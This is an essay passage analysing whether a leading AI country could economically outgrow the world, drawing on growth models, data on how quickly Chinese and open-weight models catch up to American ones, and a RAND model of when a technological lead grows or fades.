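*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, makes the most detailed case for slow growth. It models production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit total output. For example, a construction firm with infinitely fast architects would still have to wait for concrete to set.

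How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If *σ* is less than 1, GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so with *σ* at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks make up a third. Infinite productivity in those tasks would add 50% with *σ* at 0.5, but less than 20% at 0.3, the value they prefer. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

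Some evidence supports a low value. Since 2000, computers have become cheaper and computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The model predicts this decline as computers become cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy that automates both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, even infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output less than fourfold. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

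These dates rest on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, most of the evidence that machines have improved much faster than workers disappears for the business sector as a whole. The forecasts may also have changed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post by a blogger who heard Jones speak, gives 13% by 2040 as the paper's fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30%, because automation could come sooner than Jones allows.

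An appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper approximates their model with a more general equation, d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^Φ. Davidson's equation is the case where Φ is 2. If Φ is above 1, larger economies grow faster and the gap between two countries widens, while if it is below 1, the gap closes. Jones and Tonetti estimate that Φ is 0.95 if machines improve as they have across all of business, and 2.06 if they improve like computers. Davidson's first argument therefore fails on the lower estimate and works on the higher one, although in Jones and Tonetti's full model it takes about 40 years to automate the last weak links.

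**The case for an explosion within years.** *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

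Standard theory leaves room for such a result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes a growth model from Jones's own tradition and replaces human researchers with AI, whose labour equals compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, *A*. The equation for progress becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

where *δ* is a constant, *λ* reflects how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, and *β* reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, efficiency grows hyperbolically even with a fixed stock of chips. But this describes the efficiency of AI software. It takes further assumptions to get from there to steel and electricity.

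Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe what those assumptions are. They are economists who think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a textbook model can turn it into explosive growth. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as more reasonable. Explosive growth would require all of the following:

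- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the things that AI automates
- enough buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest in making it
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value
- explosive progress in technology from automated research

The authors have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

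Some of these conditions matter less for a state that is deliberately trying to outgrow others. Even if consumers preferred to spend their money on nurses and live music, the government could buy robots and power stations, as governments buy weapons in wartime. But a government order could not make the last difficult tasks automatable. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

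AI's economic effects so far are small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. It calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in the summer. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. These findings are little evidence about AGI, since Davidson's loop starts only when machines can build more machines. But the imports show that much of the money a leader spends on AI can go to foreign suppliers.

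Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson that full automation would make growth explode, but they differ over how long the last tasks would take to automate. The survey asked about AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks, whereas AGI as defined here can do essentially all of them, and in a weak-link model that difference is enormous. For the next decade, the economists' case seems stronger, because robots and factories take time to build even when the designs are free. Their case is much weaker once robots can do nearly all physical work.

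### Keeping the technology at home

A leader could not outgrow the rest, even with explosive growth, if other countries could copy its technology quickly enough. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to the Forethought argument, but is also least certain about it.

One obstacle is that AGI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. An American AI company would earn more by directing German workers in German factories as well as American ones than by serving only Americans. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise the output of physical work about tenfold before robots replace the workers, because workers would perform better, firms would be better run and more people would move into manual jobs. Much of that gain would come from factories abroad. Those factories would then build the first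 robots, which would build more there. American companies might keep much of the profit, especially if only one of them had AGI, but competition among several could leave most of it with the Germans.

To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies. Davidson can imagine two ways it might happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the state, or a US-led bloc could extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

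Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country (the US or China) could likely outgrow the rest of the world, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort to prevent technological diffusion". It is unclear whether that country would make the effort. Davidson is also unsure whether diffusion would keep the US, or a US-led bloc, from exceeding 90% of world output.

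## How followers catch up, and how far behind they are

An imitator knows from the start that an invention is possible and avoids paying for most of the approaches that failed. The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in 1981 and found that imitating one still cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long.

These savings let a follower grow faster than the leader until it runs out of things to copy and has to invent too.

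### What happened to earlier leads

To protect its industrial lead, Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. In 1789, Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning as an apprentice, sailed to the United States anyway and built working machines largely from memory. But American manufacturing took about another century to overtake Britain's. By the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while the American share rose from 15% to 32%.

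Some countries caught up faster in the twentieth century, but many failed to catch up. The table shows output per person as a percentage of the American level, based on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates.

| Country | 1950 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 73% |
| South Korea | 9% | 63% |
| China | 5% | 22% |
| India | 6% | 10% |
| Argentina | 52% | 35% |

Japan passed 80% around 1990 and then slipped back. China and India started at about the same level, but by 2022 output per person was about $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India, according to a chart in the Forethought essay. Argentina started far ahead of the others and lost ground. Engineers in all five countries could read the same textbooks, so access to knowledge cannot explain the differences. Using that knowledge took investment, schooling and competent firms, and economists still argue about which policies produced them.

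Even the fastest of these countries needed decades, because factories and skilled workers accumulate slowly. AI developers have copied one another in months.

### How knowledge of AI spreads

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a follower catching up. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI kept the training method secret but published a graph showing that the model's scores rose as it spent more compute on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement and graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques and released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's first versions.

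R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 137, and the full o1, released in December, scored 143. DeepSeek was therefore between one and about four months behind. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took about a ninetieth as much training compute as xAI's Grok 3, which got a similar score a month later. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because that version of Grok did not reason at length before answering.

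DeepSeek later fell further behind. Its V3.2 model, from December 2025, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight months earlier, in March. DeepSeek had closed most of the gap by copying one important idea, but the leaders then found other ideas.

R1 spread through published techniques and the knowledge that something works. Both channels are fast, and both depend on what the leader chooses to reveal. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, writes that American companies are now trying to reduce this diffusion, which forces followers to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods. Announcements also come later than they used to. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Followers who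 had not heard of the model could not react to it during those weeks.

Distillation lets a follower copy what a stronger model can do without learning how its developer trained it. The follower sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and it can start the day the stronger model goes on sale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It argues that stopping the practice and closing loopholes in chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such measures, and the public evidence does not show how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

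Distilled skills may also be patchy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, came close to the American frontier on several everyday tests. But it did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. On a benchmark made from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a laboratory can prevent it by keeping the model internal.

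Publishing a model's weights spreads capability fastest, because anyone with enough chips can run the model that day. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. The strongest American models are closed, so capability now spreads this way mainly from China to the rest of the world. This spread may be slowing, since Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

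Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them that isn't in any paper, such as which experiments failed. A move between two Californian companies can take weeks, but moves between countries are slower and have become rarer. A Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026) found that the number of AI scholars moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. China also depends less on returning emigrants than it once did. Nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers studied or trained in China. If AI takes over the research, fewer people will know how the newest models work, and hiring the leading developer's employees will help followers less.

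Spies and hackers can steal a laboratory's ideas or its model's weights. Stealing ideas takes longer than copying weights. A 2024 American indictment alleges that a Google engineer copied more than 500 confidential files about AI hardware over roughly a year. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and a connection of one gigabit per second could carry that in a little over six hours. A laboratory can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its servers and by keeping the model internal, so that it sits on fewer machines. Davidson still considers both spying and hacking hard to stop.

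Physical products are the hardest to keep from rivals. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a few chips or robots and taking them apart. However, taking a chip apart does not reveal how to run the factory that made it. Chinese engineers have had years to examine Nvidia's chips, but China still lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An analysis that Anthropic cites forecasts that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Catching up through reverse engineering takes years, but greater secrecy at the laboratories will not prevent it.

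### How far Chinese models are behind

A gap in months can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is what "lead" means here. Most published figures are backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

Scaling01 calculated both after the announcement of Kimi K3, using a preliminary score for the model on Epoch's index.

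| Method | Gap to the American frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 5.3 months |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch index, time for Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The first four figures are backward-looking. The last is longer because Mythos Preview was far ahead of any Chinese model and Chinese models were improving more slowly on this index.

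The two indexes differ in how they combine tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, chose its own weights and at the time gave 58% to agent tasks and short programming problems. Scaling01 regards the result as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

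p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that took different sets of tests.

CAISI, the American institute, used this formula when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied about two months. The estimates differ largely because the two sides used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, and the best models already answer nearly every GPQA-Diamond question correctly, which leaves little room for their scores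 to differ. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of V4 Pro.

This is also why percentages in headlines are a poor guide to the gap in ability. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. If two models both score above 90%, even a large difference in ability can look like a few percent.

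By December the gap looked wider. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 4 in January. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. One Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. But the new version cannot explain the later growth in the gap from 12 points to 18. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by only one.

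In July, Scaling01 suggested that China seemed to be catching up partly because American laboratories were holding back their strongest models. The gap widened in the autumn when those laboratories released new models, which fits that explanation. But American research may also have sped up, or several American releases may have fallen between two Chinese ones. A single month is too short to tell. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

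### Open models and the leading laboratories

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters to countries that have no frontier developer, because open weights are the best AI they can run without anyone's permission. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), a data analysis for Epoch AI, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in October 2025. The capability gap was eight points, which would take the frontier about seven months to gain at its average rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A recent speedup at the frontier would explain why the measured lag is shorter. When the frontier is speeding up, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

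UK AISI measures only skill at cyberattacks, but its tests are more demanding than most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July, uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of the networks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, the gap was almost seven months. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

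In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this gap had broadly held. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which was released in October and had its weights published in November, matched a model that Anthropic had released in June. This weakens the case that followers fell sharply behind during the autumn, at least in this field.

The leading American laboratories are much closer to one another. In early December, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 65 points and OpenAI's and Google's 62 each. The laboratories also keep overtaking one another. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, three to four months after GPT-5 came out. By April 2026, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates was ahead of everything on the market. Any of the three might reach AGI first, but on current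 evidence the other two would be close behind.

Most of these measurements probably understate the leader's advantage. They compare released models, while American laboratories have stronger ones in-house, and they leave out how many chips each country has to run its models on. Scaling01 adds that American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of their lead. On the other hand, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For China, four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap could easily be closer to a year.

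### The gap in chips

A follower can be close in capability and still have far less compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site is one of the largest in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. If both ran the same model, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for every one at Horinger. Once AI does much of a country's work, being able to run more copies gives it a larger workforce. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

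Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by using their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI says this is how DeepSeek has stayed close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Chinese developers also use foreign chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved another $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which the export rules did not cover as of May. Comparisons that count only data centres inside China therefore understate the computing power available to Chinese companies.

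For a time, Chinese models made up for scarce chips by being very cheap to run. A long cyberattack test cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. By December that advantage had disappeared in at least some cases. Huxiu reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01.

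### Whether technology would still spread after AGI

Davidson expects technology to spread widely after AGI, because AI companies would earn the most by directing factories and workers abroad as well as at home. German engineers, for example, would have access to the most advanced robots without having to steal anything.

Critics reply that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Suppose an automated leader makes progress 100 times faster than before, while foreign engineers still need six months to understand and reproduce a product. In those six months the leader makes progress that would previously have taken 50 years, so the copy is obsolete before it is finished. Critics also expect leaks to stop, since AI systems rather than employees would hold the secrets.

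Davidson answers that followers would use AI to copy. If AI can design a machine from scratch 100 times faster than people can, it should be able to work out the design of an existing machine at least as quickly. The disagreement can be put into a simple formula. If people would need *m* months to copy something, the leader makes progress *L* times faster than before and the follower's AI speeds up copying *F* times, then the leader gains

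m × L / F

months of old-pace progress before the copy is ready. With *m* at 6 and *L* at 100, that is 50 years if the follower has no AI, five years if its AI speeds up copying tenfold, and only six months if its AI is as fast as the leader's.

How quickly a follower can catch up depends on which AI it can use. The critics point out that in a very fast takeoff, a model six months behind might not match the best human researchers, while the leader's research was running 100 times faster. The follower would then have to rent AI from the leader. If several companies in the leading country had AGI, competition would make this fairly easy. If only one company had it, that company could keep its best model for itself, sell a weaker one, and train the weaker one to refuse to help anyone copy its products.

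At today's speeds, Davidson's argument is stronger than the critics'. METR estimates about a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, so a six-month copying delay would leave even followers with no AI only a year behind, measured at the old pace of progress. Followers also have plenty of AI, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. The critics' case would become much stronger if one company pulled far ahead and stopped selling its best models. Most of the fast ways to catch up would then close at the same time, and followers would have to rely on taking products apart, which is slow.

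Davidson and the critics also disagree about the timing of industrial growth. Davidson thinks the burst of software progress might end years before the new factories are built, which would give followers time to get equally good AI and share in the growth. The critics expect the software progress and the factory building to overlap, so the leader would already own more than half of the most useful machinery by the time others caught up. With a lead of only six months, this would require the stock of robots and factories to grow far faster than it ever has. The leader would also need to copy technology from other companies. Much of ASML's knowledge of chipmaking machines, for instance, is in its engineers' heads or on computers with no internet connection.

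### Whether being first matters

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that when a technology is useful across the whole economy, the country that adopts it most widely gains the most, even if another country leads in developing it. Wide adoption depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers and on close ties between universities and industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which made wider use of computers.

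On this view, a six-month lead in AI models matters little compared with decades of adoption. China's strategy seems to rest on a similar idea. Luong describes a feedback loop in which cheap open models attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the better models attract more users. Huxiu is pessimistic about rankings but still considers Chinese companies ahead in using AI in industry and consumer products.

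Ding's cases unfolded over decades because people had to learn new skills and firms had to reorganise. AGI could do much of that work itself, so the country that had it first might also adopt it fastest. Before AGI, a country with good engineers and a six-month-old model could well gain more than one with the newest model and few firms that know how to use it. But the country with the older model would need enough chips to run it across its whole economy, and China is furthest behind in chips.

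## A model of when a lead shrinks and when it grows

A lead widens when AI speeds up further AI research, and narrows when rivals copy the leader. Wide use of AI also affects the lead, because a country learns from the experience and earns money to buy more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, combines these forces in a model. The model shows how strong they would have to be, relative to one another, for a lead to keep growing, but it doesn't estimate how strong they actually are.

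### The three gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI workers. AI can fully replace people, so adding one equally productive AI worker for each human worker doubles an economy's labour.

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the economies. Δ*x* is the gap in technology quality, or how much a given amount of labour produces. Δ*z* is the gap in deployment, or how much AI labour each economy has put to work. Δ*h* is the gap in hardware for running AI. Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms, so if the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good as the follower's, Δ*x* is 0.41. Doubling Δ*x* squares the ratio, to 2.25.

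The gaps change over time as follows:

dΔx/dt = φ + λₓΔx + β · min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λ_zΔz − τ · max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λₕΔh

In the technology equation, *φ* is the leader's head start, an outside advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. With *φ* at 0.5, a six-month head start makes the leader's technology about 28% better. The term *λₓ*Δ*x* is the effect of the existing technology gap on its own growth. If *λₓ* is negative, the follower copies the leader and the gap closes. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. If *λₓ* is positive, good technology helps the leader improve further, faster than the follower can copy. The last term is learning from use. Running more AI produces data and experience, which improve the technology at a rate *β*. Only AI that is running counts, so this term uses the deployment gap or the hardware gap,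 whichever is smaller.

The deployment equation has its own head start, *ξ*. Better technology is cheaper and more reliable, so more firms use it, and *ρ* measures how strong this effect is. *λ_z* is always negative, because the leader runs out of new uses while the follower adopts the ones that work. The term with *τ* slows the leader when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware.

In the hardware equation, *ψ* is again a head start, and *λₕ* is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by building its own data centres and chip factories. The parameter *μ* measures how much an income gap, Δ*y*, adds to the leader's hardware. If investment responds quickly to productivity and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is Δ*x* + Δ*z*. If investment is slow, the income gap is at first only 70% of that sum, because capital accounts for the other 30% of output.

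### When hardware is plentiful

Suppose the head start is over and the leader has all the hardware it needs. A technology gap of Δ*x* keeps widening the deployment gap until imitation and saturation cancel its effect, which happens when the deployment gap reaches *ρ*Δ*x*/|*λ_z*|. Learning from that extra deployment adds *βρ*Δ*x*/|*λ_z*| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |*λₓ*|Δ*x*. The lead therefore grows if

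βρ > λₓλ_z

The right-hand side is positive when both *λ*s are negative. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel and gets the same condition from the determinant of the two equations. If *λₓ* is positive, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, the right-hand side is negative, so the lead grows no matter how weak the flywheel is.

For example, suppose *λₓ* = −0.14, *λ_z* = −0.2 and *ρ* = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. The lead shrinks if *β* is 0.1, because *βρ* is then 0.02, and grows if *β* is 0.2, because *βρ* is then 0.04.

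In the shrinking case, the gaps eventually halve every 27 years, and in the growing case they double in a little over 21 years. Both changes are slow enough that a follower could watch for a decade without being able to tell which case it was in. Without the flywheel, copying would halve the technology gap in five years, so even a flywheel too weak to make a lead permanent can make it last for a generation.

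Slow investment does not change the threshold. It delays the income gap, but the gaps in technology and deployment widen at the same pace as before.

### When hardware is scarce

If the leader wants to run more AI than its chips allow, extra demand no longer widens the gap in actual use. Only more hardware does, and the leader has to pay for it. The loop then runs from income to hardware, from hardware to deployment, from deployment to better technology, and from there back to income. With fast investment, the lead grows if

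βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ)

Sytsma calls this the hardware moat. It protects the lead even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the follower cannot afford enough chips to use what it copies.

The condition depends heavily on *μ*. Sytsma's lowest value, 0.003, corresponds to spending an extra 0.3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, roughly the level of global cloud spending in late 2025. The highest, 0.1, corresponds to 10% of GDP, as in a wartime mobilisation. With *λₓ* at −0.14 and *λₕ* at −0.2, a moat requires a *β* above 9 at the low level of spending, far above the range of 0 to 1 that Sytsma considers. At the high level, a *β* above 0.14 is enough. So in this model, a country spending at the 2025 level has no hardware moat unless its technology hardly spreads, while a country that mobilises for AI could easily have one.

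Scarce hardware still holds the leader back more often than it helps. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three *λ*s are −0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. The gaps would then double about every five years if chips were plentiful, but they halve about every 32 years when chips are scarce.

A version of the hardware loop already operates inside AI companies: as their models improve, they earn more and can buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the same loop in a model of AI progress, and notes that outside investors, not customers, still finance most of the laboratories' spending. A leader with confident investors can therefore build its advantage before the income arrives, which Sytsma's equation does not allow for. There is little evidence of the loop in whole countries yet, because AI has had so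 little measurable effect on GDP.

### Whether technology gains already feed on themselves

The sign of *λₓ* matters more than anything else in the model. It is positive only if better AI raises the leader's rate of progress by more than copying offsets.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They estimated that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To estimate the actual effect, they spread the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points that the company's models had gained since February 2025. This gives about 9% a point, but staff probably overestimated the gain.

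If 9% is right, *λₓ* would be negative even without copying. But that figure is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little measurable help to giving a great deal, so the current value is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. They also published their estimate a month before METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic.

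Crossing the threshold in AI research might not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones because a computer can check the results. Δ*x* in Sytsma's model covers technology across the whole economy, so an explosion confined to programming and mathematics would count for much less.

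Sytsma allows *λₓ* to be as high as 0.5, based on Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. AI software has recently doubled its efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automation makes this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of it stays with the leader:

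0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The quarter is a guess. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also assumes that the follower never automates its own research, although a follower six months behind might do so six months later. Finally, the result is the amount the gap widens in a year, whereas *λₓ* must be multiplied by the existing gap to give that amount. The two are equal only when Δ*x* is 1, which is when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. With a positive *λₓ*, the gap widens by more each year, rather than by the same amount as it would with a constant speed advantage.

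The lower limit, −0.30, might not be low enough. It comes from estimates of how fast ordinary research loses its value, and it means that copying takes at least 2.3 years to halve a gap. AI developers have caught up with one another much faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Gan took two assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These imply that copying closes about 10.6% of the gap a month, which would halve it in six and a half months. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

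These numbers are illustrative, and copying a model is easier than copying an economy's technology, but they show how much the outcome depends on the speed of copying. At Gan's rate, *λₓ* is about −1.3. With *λ_z* at −0.2, the lead would shrink even if *β* and *ρ* were both 0.5, the middle of Sytsma's range. If *λₓ* were −0.14 instead, the same flywheel would be nine times as strong as it needed to be for the lead to grow.

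### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of them, drawing each value uniformly from a range.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *λₓ*, copying or self-reinforcement | −0.30 to 0.50 | ageing of research; Eth and Davidson |
| *λ_z*, catching up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | spread of smartphones |
| *λₕ*, catching up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | construction times of chip factories and data centres |
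| *μ*, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | cloud spending; wartime mobilisation |
| *β*, learning from use | 0 to 1 | none |
| *ρ*, better technology to wider use | 0 to 1 | none |

Each run covered 20 years. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. Roughly 40% to 60% of runs reached that ratio, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

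| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Lead fades (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead fades, because whether the lead grows does not depend on the size of the initial gap. When the lead does grow, it reaches a hundredfold sooner with a longer head start. Given enough time, a three-month lead in this model can become as decisive as a two-year one.

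In the remaining runs, the lead was still growing after 20 years but had not reached a hundredfold. The leader in these runs was only about 30% richer on average. These runs meet the definition of a decisive economic advantage, but most governments would consider a gap of that size ordinary.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *λₓ*. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone, 80 through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. The flywheel rarely produces so large a gap because growing deployment usually runs into a chip shortage, after which the outcome depends on reinvestment. The summary article *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that runs with a positive *λₓ* took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, though some took only three. The median for runs that relied on accumulation alone was about 14.5 years.

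These shares are not probabilities, because the headline result depends largely on the range Sytsma chose for *λₓ*. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive value from the start. About 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Had the range included only negative values, the overall share would have been about 5% instead of half.

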